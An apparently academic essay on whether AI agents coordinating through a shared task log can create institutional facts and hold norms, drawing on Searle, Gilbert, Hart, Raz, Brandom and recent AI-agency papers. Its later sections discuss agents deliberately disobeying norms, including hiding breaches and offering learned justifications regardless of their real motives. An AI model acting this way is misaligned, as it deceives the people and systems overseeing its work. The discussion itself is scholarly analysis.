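Searle starts from a world that already contains conscious human beings and asks how they create money and marriage. The case against AI agents comes from his philosophy of mind. His theory of institutions doesn't argue that only conscious human beings could create them.

In 1980, Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions. The man follows the rulebook and returns answers so good that they take him for a native speaker, but he understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since a program only manipulates symbols according to their form. He accepted that machines could think, because he regarded the brain as a machine, but he held that a thinking machine would need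 causal powers like the brain's as well as the right program.

If Searle is right about this, AI agents cannot create institutional facts by themselves. On his view, such a fact requires someone to represent a thing as having a status and others to accept that representation, and both require a mind. An agent that writes "First name against a job holds it" has therefore produced a sentence that people could use to make a declaration, but it hasn't declared anything, and the agents that follow the sentence haven't accepted anything.

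People could still create institutional facts through machines. A bank's computers may credit an account overnight, and the customer then has the money because people accept the bank's system as settling who has how much. Carlini decided that a text file in a shared folder would count as a claim on a task, so a file written by one of his agents could really reserve the task. By contrast, the operator of the task log has never looked at the log. An instruction to keep notes there hardly gives the notes authority over who does what, so it is doubtful that agent 3's claim rests on any person's acceptance.

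Many philosophers reject the conclusion that Searle drew from the Chinese room. A common reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system, which might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle's theory of status functions is independent of this dispute, so someone who thinks that language models have beliefs, or states near enough to beliefs, can accept his whole account of institutions and conclude that AI agents can create them.

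### Joint commitment and the we-mode

Searle's account of acting together suggests what makes acceptance collective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts his example of people in a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers might make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers act together, and Searle thinks the difference is in their minds. Each dancer has an intention of the form "We are running to the shelter", which cannot be reduced to "I am running" plus beliefs about the others. Someone can have such an intention alone. A man who thinks he is helping a driver push a stalled car may intend that *we* push it, even if the other person is only stretching his calves or is a hallucination.

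Margaret Gilbert focuses instead on the relation between people. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack strides ahead, Sue is entitled to rebuke him. Gilbert infers that they owe it to each other to keep walking together. They have a joint commitment, which they formed by both openly expressing their readiness for it and can end only together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013), people can be jointly committed in this way to believing or accepting something "as a body" even if none of them personally believes it.

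Parts of Gilbert's account suit AI agents. She does not require private conviction, and she says a joint commitment needs no single centre of consciousness. Everything in the task log happens in the open. An agent that enters its name under the rule arguably expresses readiness to be bound by it, and the holder's complaint about an intruder resembles Sue's rebuke. But Gilbert also describes a joint commitment as a commitment of the will, created by the wills of two or more people. It is unclear whether an AI agent has a will to bind, or lasts long enough to be held to a commitment. An agent that begins work today does not remember what earlier agents agreed to, and at most joins the commitment when it makes its first entry.

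Gilbert's account also faces objections that have nothing to do with AI. Its claim that Jack cannot leave the walk without Sue's agreement seems too strict. Expressing readiness to each other already looks like something people do together, so joint commitment may presuppose what it is supposed to explain. Michael Bratman denies that acting together requires obligations at all. In his example, a pillager and a lazy plunderer raid a village together, and the pillager isn't entitled to complain that his partner isn't looking hard enough for loot. Bratman thinks that acting together usually creates obligations because people should live up to expectations they have deliberately created, and that this principle doesn't oblige anyone to help with a raid. Gilbert replies that the plunderer does owe the pillager his effort, but that this obligation isn't a moral one. If she is right, agents in the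 task log could have obligations to one another without having any moral standing, but it would also be less clear why anyone should care about such obligations.

Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller analyzed joint intention by starting with individuals' intentions. In their analysis, someone intends a joint action if she intends to do her part, believes that the others will do theirs, and believes that everyone involved believes the conditions for success are in place. Searle replied with an example in which business graduates who have read Adam Smith each intend to help humanity by pursuing their own interests, and each believe that the others will do the same. The graduates seem to satisfy the analysis even though they aren't cooperating.

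Tuomela later distinguished between the I-mode and the we-mode. A person in the I-mode may act as a member of a group, but her commitments are private. In the we-mode, she regards herself as bound by what the group collectively accepts. An agent in the I-mode would leave job 14 alone because duplicating work would waste its own time, while an agent in the we-mode would leave it alone because the group accepts that the job is agent 3's. These motives lead to different behavior when an agent would gain by taking the job and no other agent would notice.

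Tuomela's conditions are mostly about what a group member's attitudes do, such as how they guide her contribution and tie it to what others accept. They leave open whether AI agents can share acceptance, while Searle's requirement of consciousness settles the question. But an agent still has to treat itself as bound by the group, and its use of "we" is poor evidence that it does, because an agent will probably fill its notes with the word if its prompt tells it that it belongs to a team.

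### From acceptance to recognition

In *Making the Social World* (2010), Searle began to speak of "recognition" as well as acceptance, because "acceptance" had suggested approval. People who hate a regime can recognize its officials, and someone who finds a rule pointless can go along with it. He also allowed that an institution such as money can persist without active cooperation, as long as each person recognizes that the banknotes are money and believes that the others do too.

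This requirement is easier for AI agents to meet, because they don't need to endorse the rule or have the special intention that distinguishes the dancers from the people caught in the rain. Each agent only has to recognize that agent 3 holds job 14 and believe that the others recognize it too. Since they all read the same file, they would have good grounds for that belief.

But recognition is still a state of mind, so weakening the requirement makes no difference to anyone persuaded by the Chinese room argument. For someone who identifies beliefs by how they function, the agents in the task log may well meet the requirement. The weaker requirement also brings Searle closer to the expectation view, which has always relied on individual attitudes and beliefs about other people's attitudes. His view still differs in the content of those attitudes, because the agents must recognize that agent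 3 has a right to job 14, not merely expect that agent 3 will do it and that any other agent who takes it will meet with complaints.

### Money that exists only as entries

Banknotes fit "X counts as Y" because there is a piece of paper for people to count as money. Most money isn't like that. In an exchange he published with John Searle, Barry Smith discusses the money in his bank account. Searle had written that a blip on a computer disk could be money. Smith objects that nobody can buy anything with a blip. He argues that the blip *represents* the money, just as an IOU records a debt without being the debt. If so, the money in his account is a Y without an X, because no physical object counts as that money.

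Searle conceded that the blips only represent money and that he had been wrong about them. But he denied that this damages his theory, because a status can outlast whatever created it. If someone makes a promise aloud on Tuesday, the obligation remains on Wednesday, though the sound is gone. A corporation need not have any physical form. In Searle's lecture on language, such cases become the main evidence for the importance of declarations. The bank keeps a record, and the amount of money a customer has changes only through changes to that record. Everything in the task log is of this kind. An entry represents agent 3's hold on the job, but no object counts as that hold.

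The Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris holds that a social object is a recorded act. The act must involve at least two people, and the record may be on paper, in a computer file or in somebody's memory. A marriage is then an act recorded in the register, and no collective state of mind has to sustain it from day to day. On this theory, claims in the task log seem to be clear examples of social objects, because they come into being when agents write them down. Ferraris has people in mind, so his theory would still need an argument that one program's writing and another's reading amount to an act between two parties. With that argument, the record would replace the shared acceptance that Searle requires.

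Smith's examples also count against Ferraris. In one, a Dutch painting turns up in the cellar of a family in Genoa, and ten years of research establish that the family became its rightful owner through a meeting in Amsterdam a century ago. Smith argues that if the family owns the painting now, it also did so during the ninety years when no document recorded the fact. Memories of the meeting could serve as the record only while those who attended were alive. So ownership seems distinct from any record of it.

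If the task log loses agent 3's entry, the other agents may have no other way to learn of the claim. So they depend on the record more than the family does, but this doesn't show that the record and the claim are the same thing.

### Institutions as copied behavior

In *A Behavioral Theory of Social Institutions*, Megan Henricks Stotts (2026) defines institutions without reference to mental states. She begins with cases in which people are mistaken about their own institutions. For example, the judges and lawyers of a court system may sincerely believe that it promotes justice, although it imprisons members of one racial group far more often than others. She argues that what an institution is depends on what it does.

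On her account, people and their behavior make up an institution when the behavior falls into roles that help one another to bring about some result, and three further conditions hold:

- **Copying:** those who hold a role copy some of its behavior from earlier holders, or from their own past conduct in it. They need not be aware of doing so.
- **Succession:** someone has given up at least one role and someone else has taken it over.
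- **Alternatives:** other arrangements, equally easy to adopt at the start, would have promoted the same result.

Stotts uses ants to explain why these conditions are needed. A colony has queens, nurses and foragers, and ants move between roles, but they do not learn the roles from one another. They respond to their surroundings in ways presumably shaped by their genes, and they have no equally accessible alternative to living in a colony. People stranded on an island who appoint a leader and a judge do have alternatives, but if they all die before anyone passes on a role, she says they organized themselves without founding an institution.

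Stotts accepts that non-conscious machines could in principle have an institution if they were sophisticated enough to meet the conditions, which include being able to copy one another. The task log plausibly meets two of the other conditions. The agents could have divided the jobs differently, by drawing lots or letting one agent assign them, and when agent 3 deletes its name, another agent can take over as holder of job 14. It is less certain that the agents copy one another. They do if they enter their names because they see that earlier agents did so, but if their training disposes every instance of the model to do it, they are like the ants. An agent that simply obeys the line at the top of the file is somewhere in between, because the line is an instruction, but it exists because of what earlier agents did.

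Calling "holder of job 14" a role is also a little artificial when every agent does the same sort of work. Stotts defines roles by contrast, with some people doing one thing and refraining from another while others do the reverse. The planners and workers in Cursor's later arrangement fit this definition better, although the engineers divided them up.

Stotts is explaining complex organizations such as governments and universities, and she expressly leaves social norms and laws aside. She also postpones the question of whether institutions have any normative force of their own. Even on a favourable verdict, then, her theory shows only that a group could have something institution-like without minds. It doesn't show that agent 3 would have any right to job 14, and Searle thought instructions and equilibria had failed on that same point.

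### Roles that people give to machines

Suppose an insurance company lets an AI system approve claims. If the system approves a £400 claim, the company owes the customer £400, just as it would if a human clerk in the same post had approved it. This symmetry is the basis of an argument that non-conscious AI systems can make declarations and even be members of a group. On this view, they do so by occupying what its proponent calls "agential roles", positions with conferred powers to create or change institutional facts on the group's behalf.

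The system may be able to make a declaration even if it has no intentions, because institutions often disregard intentions. Smith mentions auction houses where lifting a finger counts as a binding promise even if the bidder didn't mean to lift it. If an accidental twitch can create a debt, then presumably so can the output of a system that the company chose for the purpose.

The argument is persuasive for AI systems inside human organizations, and it is compatible with much of what Searle holds, since people accept the company's procedures and the procedures give the system its powers. It is harder to apply to the task log. No person gave agent 3 the power to make a job unavailable to the other agents by writing its name in the log. The other agents might have given it that power, but only if they were able to confer powers, which is what is in doubt. If an operator had told the agents to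 decide among themselves who does what, agent 3's entry would get its authority from her, even if she never read the log.

### "Counts as" rules in software

Computer scientists had turned Searle's formula into rules a program could apply long before language models could run a task queue. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, builds a framework on rules of the form "A counts-as B in context C". For example, paper that bears the right European Union symbols counts as money within the Union. Given a list of events, a program can work out which institutional facts follow. Some of King's rules change other rules, for example by making a government's vote for a change count as enacting it.

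Related work distinguishes between what an agent is *able* to do and what it has the institutional power to do. Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, adopt a definition from a 1996 paper by Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, on which an agent has institutional power if a social or legal framework enables its actions to change institutional facts. They illustrate it with an owner who leaves goods with a broker to sell. Their model has two layers. One contains the physical process, such as where the goods are and who can hand them over. The other lists everyone's current powers and duties, and a set of rules updates this list whenever something happens in the process:

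| Event | Effect on powers and duties |
|---|---|
| The owner instructs the broker to sell | The broker acquires a duty to sell |
| The broker sells | The duty ends |
| The broker goes bankrupt | The broker loses the power to sell, and the creditor gains the power to seize the goods |
| The creditor seizes the goods | The creditor's power to seize ends |

One layer can be present without another. If the broker goes bankrupt after receiving the instruction but before selling, it loses the power to sell but can still hand the goods on its shelf to a buyer. If the creditor then seizes the goods, the broker still has a duty to sell them but no longer has them. Marino and colleagues call the first situation a failure of "formal institutional legitimacy", by which they mean only that the broker is able to do something no current power covers, whether or not the arrangement is just.

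They also prove that in their model, changing the rules about powers never changes what anyone is able to do. To stop the bankrupt broker from selling, the designer has to change the process. Similarly, a new line in the task log can take away an agent's power to claim job 14, but preventing the agent from doing the job would take something like a lock. If agent 3 crashes while its name is in the log, it has a duty it can no longer fulfill. The designer can fix that with a rule alone, such as one that ends a claim after an hour without progress.

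Such a model can expose these faults before any agent runs into them. It can't show whether agents accept the rules, because the modeller stipulates the starting powers and the rules, and the list then updates by definition. If an experimenter replaced the broker, owner and creditor with agents that had never heard of the rules, the model would assign them the same powers and duties. King's rules for changing rules have the same limitation. They can determine whether a vote counts as enacting a law, given an earlier rule about votes, but the earliest rule must have some other source. In the task log, no prior rule gave any agent the power to add a line at the top of the file. If the line has any authority, it comes from the way the agents treated it, as with Sally.

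### When the record is wrong

Suppose agent 3 claims job 14 first, but a faulty script then replaces its name in the file with agent 7's. Every agent that opens the file afterwards treats agent 7 as the holder. Smith describes a similar case, in which a man kills a landowner, hides her body and alters the land register, so that everyone takes him for the owner. Smith says the man *counts* as the owner but *isn't* the owner. Land registers have been altered in real life too. Between 1945 and 1949, the authorities in eastern Germany blacked out old titles or removed the pages, and then entered new titles.

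Searle replies that anyone who calls the murderer's title false is relying on criteria for ownership that people accept, and is giving those criteria priority over how people treat this particular man. Ownership therefore still depends on acceptance, because people must accept the criteria. If the agents accept the rule "First name against a job holds it", agent 3 still holds job 14, even though none of them knows it.

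It is harder to say which rule they accept. "The first name entered holds the job" and "The name now in the file holds the job" gave the same answer until the script failed. An experimenter could find out which one the agents accept by showing them an older copy of the file. If they put agent 3's name back, the file was wrong by their own standard. If they carry on as before, the file could not have been wrong, because only its current contents ever mattered to them. Agents with no memory and no older copies could apply only the rule about current contents, whatever the line at the top said. A version history such as git's therefore allows the group to have a standard by which its own record can be wrong.

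Ferraris's theory has trouble with this case if the only record of agent 3's act is gone, although agent 3's private notes might still record it. Stotts's account seems to favour agent 7, since agent 7 is doing the holder's work while the others stay away. Under the two-layer model, agent 3 could stay on the list of holders while the file shows agent 7, unless the designer had written a rule giving effect to the script's edit.

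### When every agent ignores the record

Suppose the file is accurate, the rule is still at the top, and the harness enters each agent's name automatically, but the agents take whatever jobs they like and none complains. A program applying "counts as" rules would still report that agent 3 holds job 14. Ferraris's theory seems to imply the same, because the record is intact. He could reply that the record is no longer in force, but then something besides the record, such as use or acceptance, must explain why some records are in force and others aren't.

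Searle says institutional facts last only as long as people recognize them, so on his view agent 3 holds nothing. Stotts reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. In one of her examples, the leaders of a dangerous sport announce that a new body of doctors will stop any game in which serious injury is likely, but nobody ever sends a doctor. The leaders and spectators all believe that doctors are watching, yet the body doesn't exist, because nobody does its job. She could say the same of agents that all wrote in their notes that claims were binding and then took claimed jobs anyway, whereas Searle might have to admit that such agents recognized the claims.

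On Gilbert's view, the claims might survive even this. If the agents had jointly committed themselves to the rule, one agent's disregard for it would not release the others, and general disregard would end the commitment only if it amounted to an agreement to end it. Searle similarly thinks that the obligations created by promises survive even if most people break most of their promises. So the agents' failure to comply doesn't settle whether agent 3 still has a claim. Their response when agent 3 objects would be better evidence. Agents that answer "The names in that file mean nothing" don't recognize the claim, while agents that offer excuses appear to. But language models apologize readily to almost anyone who complains, so an apology is weak evidence unless the agent also gives the job back.

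## The view that a norm exists only where agents take it as a reason

An agent that takes job 14, then gives it back and apologizes, may think it should have followed the rule, or it may have worked out that returning the job is the quickest way to stop the complaints. On the expectation view, there can be a norm in either case, as long as the agents believe that others think they ought to comply. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set a stricter condition, that a group has a rule only if at least some of its members use it as a standard and not merely to predict what will happen to them.

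### Predicting trouble and accepting a rule

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart compared going to the cinema on Saturdays with taking off one's hat in church. Many people in a town may go to the cinema, but nobody criticizes a neighbour who stays at home. If the men in a congregation take off their hats, they will criticize a man who keeps his on and regard his breach as a good reason for the criticism. Hart called this attitude the internal aspect of rules. People who take the internal point of view treat a pattern of conduct as a standard for themselves and others, and use words like "ought" and "wrong" to apply it.

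Someone who watches a junction for long enough can predict that cars will stop when the light turns red. This observer treats the red light as a sign that cars will stop, as dark clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers treat it as a signal *to* stop. A driver can also take the observer's attitude and stop only because the police might be watching. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes called such a person the "bad man", someone who wants to know only what the courts will do to him. Shapiro (2006) points out in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* that Hart used the internal point of view to discredit theories that put sanctions at the centre of law. The bad man sees a breach as grounds for expecting punishment, but someone who accepts the rule also sees it as grounds for punishing.

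Hart would say that the shopkeepers who pay a gang to leave their windows alone are obliged to pay but have no obligation to. In the task log, an agent that avoids claimed jobs only because the others would refuse its work is in the same position.

People can accept a rule in Hart's sense without morally approving of it. They may accept it out of long-term self-interest, because they want to do as others do, or without having thought about it. Not everyone has to accept it, either. Hart held that a legal system needs its officials to accept the rules that identify valid law, while ordinary citizens might obey for any reason. Similarly, a few agents that reviewed everyone's work and rejected jobs done by non-holders could sustain the rule, even if the other agents only predicted the rejections.

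It is less clear what the attitude consists of. Kaplan (2023), in *The Internal Point of View*, describes Hart's theory as fundamentally psychological because it explains legal systems by an attitude of officials, and argues that philosophers still lack an adequate account of that attitude. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, on his blog Leiter Reports (2022), says that later commentators have misunderstood Hart's analysis. He considers it behaviorist in the manner of Gilbert Ryle, who explained many mental states as dispositions to behave in certain ways. If Leiter is right, an AI agent accepts the rule when it is disposed to comply, to criticize breaches and to concede that criticism of its own breaches is fair. If acceptance requires a further inner state, the same conduct is only evidence of acceptance.

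### Reasons that exclude other reasons

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Joseph Raz distinguished ordinary reasons, which are weighed against each other, from reasons about which reasons to act on. In one of his examples, a man promises his wife that he will make decisions about their son's education only in the boy's interests. If one school is cheaper, that is still a reason to choose it, but the promise is a reason not to act on that reason. Raz called this an exclusionary reason. He held that a mandatory rule gives people both a reason to do what it requires and an exclusionary reason not to act on some of the considerations against it.

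In the task log, agent 7 has just finished job 13 and still has the relevant code in its context, so it would finish job 14 much faster than agent 3, which has claimed the job but barely started. Taking the job would lose the group about 30 minutes, because agent 3 would complain and the others would have to decide whose version to keep. The table compares three ways agent 7 might reason. In the second, it counts the rule as an extra consideration worth 100 minutes, so it takes the job only if doing so would save more than 130 minutes.

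| Time saved by taking job 14 | Weighs only the trouble | Also gives the rule a weight | Treats the rule as excluding speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| 50 minutes | Takes it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| 200 minutes | Takes it | Takes it | Leaves it |

An exclusionary reason excludes only certain kinds of consideration. If agent 3's work on job 14 were deleting other agents' files, agent 7 could step in without abandoning the rule, because the rule excludes arguments about who is faster but was not meant to exclude arguments about deleting files.

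An exclusionary reason differs from a very heavy one when the competing reasons are of different kinds. Suppose that damage to another agent's files would normally matter to agent 7 about as much as losing 60 minutes. If that damage makes it take over job 14 but a saving of 200 minutes doesn't, no single weight for the rule can explain both choices. In every other case anyone is likely to try, an agent that gave the rule a weight of 10,000 minutes would behave like the agent in the last column.

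For Raz, excluding a reason means not acting on it, and people may still think about it. So agent 7 can write "I could do this faster" in its notes, move on, and still be treating the rule as exclusionary. Excluding good reasons can also make sense, because agent 7's estimate may be wrong, and the log would save nobody any time if every agent reconsidered every claim. In his work on authority, Raz took up the separate question of whether a particular rule deserves this treatment.

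### Norms as shared attitudes

Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood apply a similar idea to whole groups in *Explaining Norms* (2013). For them, a norm is a cluster of normative attitudes that people know they share, such as judgments that people must or must not do something, and dispositions to resent or disapprove of those who act otherwise. A norm can exist without a regular practice. If everyone in a group condemned gossip and knew that the others did too, the group would have a norm against gossip even if they all gossiped.

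Bicchieri holds that the women who wear a veil that most of them dislike have a norm of wearing it. On Brennan and his co-authors' account, the women are mistaken in thinking they have a norm, because they lack the attitudes that would constitute one. AI agents that complied only because each predicted the others' disapproval could be making the same mistake.

The four philosophers also distinguish social norms from moral ones by what people take to justify them. Someone who thinks that mourners must wear black will usually cite the local practice as part of the justification, while someone who condemns cruelty won't. An agent that respects claims because that is how its group divides work has the attitude that fits a social norm. An agent that would think it wrong to take another's job whatever the group did has an attitude closer to a moral one, perhaps acquired in training. Both agents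 would object to a theft of job 14, but only the first should drop its objection if the group openly switches to another way of dividing jobs.

People who hold this view think the point of norms is to make people accountable to one another. That is why they care about attitudes that support criticism and not only about coordination, which a group can often achieve without holding anyone to account.

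### Limits on action and decisions about norms

Researchers who build systems of interacting programs have had a version of this dispute since the 1990s. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz treated a norm, or "social law", as a restriction on the actions available to the agents. A designer might stop mobile robots from colliding by fixing in advance which way each may travel along a row. The robots need not know the law exists, because the designer has removed the forbidden moves from their options.

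Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi objected that this leaves out the agent's own relation to the norm. On their account, an agent must first recognize that something is a norm, which takes a belief about what the norm requires and of whom. It must then decide whether to adopt the norm as a goal. It may do so to avoid punishment, because it shares the norm's purpose, or simply because it is the norm. It may also understand the norm and refuse to adopt it. Hart's point about the bad man therefore also applies to designing agents, since two programs could comply equally often through different processes.

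A lock on job 14 would be a restriction in Shoham and Tennenholtz's sense, but the line "First name against a job holds it" restricts nothing until an agent reads and responds to it. A language model clearly represents the rule in some sense, because it can restate the rule, apply it to new cases and explain what would breach it. Conte and Castelfranchi's second requirement is harder to establish, because the model may comply with a sentence in its prompt without deciding whether to adopt it.

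### Deliberate disobedience

In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) define disobedience as the intentional violation of a norm. They argue that an intelligent agent should be capable of it because no designer can foresee every situation in which following a rule would be a mistake. They also warn against replacing norms with constraints wherever software makes this easy, since violations can show that a rule needs to change.

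They distinguish four types of disobedience by what the agent argues, whether it wants others to know and how it regards the sanction. Each has a counterpart in the task log:

| Type | The agent's attitude | Example in the task log |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | Hides the breach and hopes to avoid the sanction | Takes an easy job from its holder and leaves no entry |
| Norm exception | Offers a justification and expects the group to waive the sanction | Takes over job 14 because agent 3 has crashed and others are waiting |
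| Civil disobedience | Acts openly, accepts the sanction and argues for a new rule | Takes over the job and writes that claims should expire after an hour |
| Trolling | Acts openly, gives no reason and wants the sanction | Takes claimed jobs and boasts about it |

Forgetting to release a lock, as Cursor's agents did, would be an unintentional violation. The proposed system first checks whether a norm applied and whether the agent breached it, then whether a justification is strong enough to waive the sanction. It classifies the remaining breaches and responds to each type differently. For example, it sanctions civil disobedience but also records it as a signal for reform. If an agent's argument fails the checks, the breach counts as direct disobedience by default.

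Slavkovik and colleagues also model the agent's decision. For each pair of options, the agent separately adds up how strongly its reasons support one option and how strongly they count against the other. In their example, activists who want to promote breastfeeding and breast self-examination consider openly posting images that a social media platform bans. The support for posting totals 8 and the case against it totals 3, so posting is acceptable. The case against obeying the ban totals 5 and the support for obeying it totals 4, so the agent's reasons require it to post. The researchers chose these weights as an illustration and ran no experiment.

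The norm affects this calculation through the expected sanction and the value of preserving general compliance. Holmes's bad man could use the same method and give general compliance no value. The norm also doesn't work as an exclusionary reason, because the agent weighs every consideration. An agent could therefore disobey deliberately, and for reasons, without ever having taken the norm itself as a reason. The institution might not be able to tell, since it sees only the agent's conduct and arguments. An agent that had learned which justifications earn a waiver could give them regardless of why it acted.

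*Do androids dream of normative endorsement?* (Podschwadek, 2017) also connects following rules with refusing them. Podschwadek argues that a praiseworthy agent must endorse moral rules as guides to action, not follow them only from fear of punishment or because a designer hardwired the behavior. To endorse rules, the agent must assess its own beliefs and desires and decide which are good reasons. Podschwadek thinks an artificial agent could do this, perhaps without being conscious. But the same capacity would make the agent less reliable, because it could notice that the rules were incomplete or inconsistent and stop following them.

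### The case that AI agents cannot take anything as a reason

In a 2015 discussion of autonomous weapons, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave an influential argument that machines can't act for reasons. They imagined a racist who joins the army to kill people of a certain ethnicity when his country fights a just war against them. Even if he kills only legitimate targets, something is wrong with what he does, because he doesn't act for the right reasons. They argued that a machine can't act for the right reasons either, whether that requires having beliefs and desires or taking a consideration to count in favour of an act. If they are right, an AI agent that left job 14 alone would be conforming to the rule without acting on it.

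The argument assumes that machines lack beliefs and desires, and much of the later debate is about that premise. In *Decision-makers without Reasons*, a doctoral thesis at Utrecht, Graff argues that neither of the main accounts of motivating reasons justifies attributing such reasons to AI systems. He also denies that they have moral reasons, because they don't share the human "form of life", Wittgenstein's term for the shared activities and responses that give words their meaning. This second argument applies less obviously to a rule about who does job 14, since the agents share a queue, a file and a way of using both.

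Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments. Such an agent needs "intrinsic intentionality", meaning states that are about something for the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect, and he bases his argument on how they produce text. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, or fragment of text, and a procedure selects one. Randomness in the selection can produce different answers to the same prompt, but Keshet argues that it doesn't make the model their author.

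Keshet thinks the argument also applies to models that write out their reasoning. Such a model may produce several candidate solutions and pick the most frequent or consistent one, but it selects statistically and doesn't recognize any of the candidates as a competing reason. By the same argument, agent 7 is only producing likely text when it writes "Job 14 is taken, so I should leave it".

Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but few defenders of AI agency say it is. A model can also select the most probable token every time, and Keshet's argument would have to apply equally to that model. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about intrinsic intentionality, which Keshet supports partly with Searle's Chinese room. People who reject Searle's argument will say that "statistical selection" and "responding to reasons" may describe one process at two levels, as "neurons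 firing" and "changing one's mind" do. Keshet replies that matching inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. This reply works only against the crudest version of functionalism, because functionalists, who identify mental states by their causal roles, usually care about the organization between input and output too.

His description of training is also incomplete. He writes that models learn to predict the next token from human text and that sampling plays no part in training. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own outputs and training strengthens the tendencies behind those that score well. Reinforcement learning doesn't give the model commitments, but it does mean we can't infer what a model's internal processes do from the claim that it only learned to predict text.

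Even if Keshet is right about moral responsibility, following a norm may require less. A five-year-old who protests that her brother has moved out of turn is using a rule as a standard, although few people would hold her morally responsible as they would an adult. Another objection draws on enactivism, which, as Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, grounds agency in the organization of living things. Living things maintain themselves, so some conditions are good or bad for them. On this view, an agent in the task log has no norms of its own, because nothing it does keeps it in existence.

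### The case that they can

The functionalist case starts from Donald Davidson's undemanding account of acting for a reason, which Fourie also summarizes. On this account, a person acts for a reason when a favourable attitude towards something and a belief about how to achieve it both cause the action and make sense of it. If beliefs and attitudes are whatever states play those roles, the question is whether an AI agent has any such states.

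In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for intention that doesn't require looking inside the agent. Alice, for example, waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow. More generally, an agent acts with the intention of producing an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once that action was also certain to produce the outcome. An observer can therefore guarantee an outcome in advance and see whether the agent acts differently.

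Ward and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. That is evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help. In another exchange, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It kept hinting when the user said "apple" but stopped when the user said "banana".

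People often have several reasons for acting, and each may be insufficient alone. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that would change the agent's choice if they were all fixed together. In the task log, for example, agent 7 may leave job 14 alone to avoid duplicating work, to avoid complaints and to comply with the rule. An experimenter can remove the risk of duplication by having agent 3 stand ready to skip the job if anyone else does it, and can switch off complaints and refusals. If agent 7 still leaves the job, the experimenter can have agent 3 give it permission, so that taking the job would also comply with the rule. If agent 7 then takes it, compliance was one of its aims.

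One of the exchanges with GPT-4 shows that the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have shifted the balance between helpfulness and avoiding harm. A note in the task log that complaints are off could have similar side effects, such as making an agent suspect a test. The researchers prove that their behavioral definition matches one based on the agent's own beliefs and goals if the agent chooses optimally under every such change. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models fit this description.

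Intending to comply is also not enough for Hart's internal point of view, which includes using the rule to judge others. An agent might intend to comply in its own work but not care when agent 5 takes agent 3's job.

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) defends a broader capacity, weak reasons-responsiveness, an idea she takes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent has this capacity if, in at least one situation where it had sufficient reason to act differently, it would recognize that reason and act on it. She argues that current language models show some of this capacity, because developers ask them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. A model asked to assess a friend's mediocre novel has to work out how much truth to tell, and no fixed procedure settles that.

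The standard is low, however. An agent that respected every claim unless the file contained one particular warning would pass, even if it ignored every other good reason to intervene. Fischer and Ravizza themselves later required that an agent recognize reasons in an intelligible pattern. Sekatskaya also moves quickly from the claim that a model tracks its users' reasons to the claim that it has reasons of its own. She asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons couldn't respond to its own. One answer is that an interpreter can convey a speaker's reasons without acting on any of them. Her argument is more convincing as a reply to the claim that language models can't process reasons at all than as proof that they adopt any.

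### Keeping score

Robert Brandom's account of commitment starts from what people do to one another. In his view, someone who makes an assertion undertakes a commitment, and others keep track of what follows from it and whether the speaker is entitled to it. Brandom calls this scorekeeping. Each participant keeps a score for everyone else, and there is no official score.

When agent 3 enters its name beside job 14, it commits itself to doing the job. The other agents become entitled to rely on that commitment and lose any entitlement to start the job themselves. If agent 5 learns that agent 3 has crashed, it may stop recognising the claim while agent 7 still honours it and objects. The two can then argue about whether the objection is justified. A parrot that had learned to say "taken" whenever it saw a name beside a job would not understand the claim in Brandom's sense, because an agent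 must also grasp what the claim implies, what would justify it and what is incompatible with it.

Language models can draw these inferences, at least in ordinary cases, and could keep a file of each agent's commitments. But the file would be only a list unless the agents held one another to those commitments, and it is unclear whether AI agents can do that in the relevant sense.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies that language models keep score. When a person talks to a model, he argues, the model only supplies candidate moves, while the person decides whether an output is correct and is responsible for acting on it. An output that no human reads has no standing in communication. Likewise, when interacting models settle on a convention, the pattern counts as a norm only if humans take it up at some stage. He holds that more capable models would make no difference, because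 undertaking a commitment is a matter of one's position in a practice, and no behavior can prove that an agent occupies that position.

In the position Fenoglio describes, others can challenge and sanction a participant, who bears the consequences when they withdraw its entitlements. The agents in the task log seem to meet much of this description. They challenge intruders and refuse their work, and they might also stop honouring claims by an agent that had abandoned its last six jobs. The claim that only a practice with humans in it can count needs a separate argument, because the analysis of conversations between a person and a model can't settle what happens when models respond to one another. Fenoglio leaves open whether artificial systems could qualify within some future institution.

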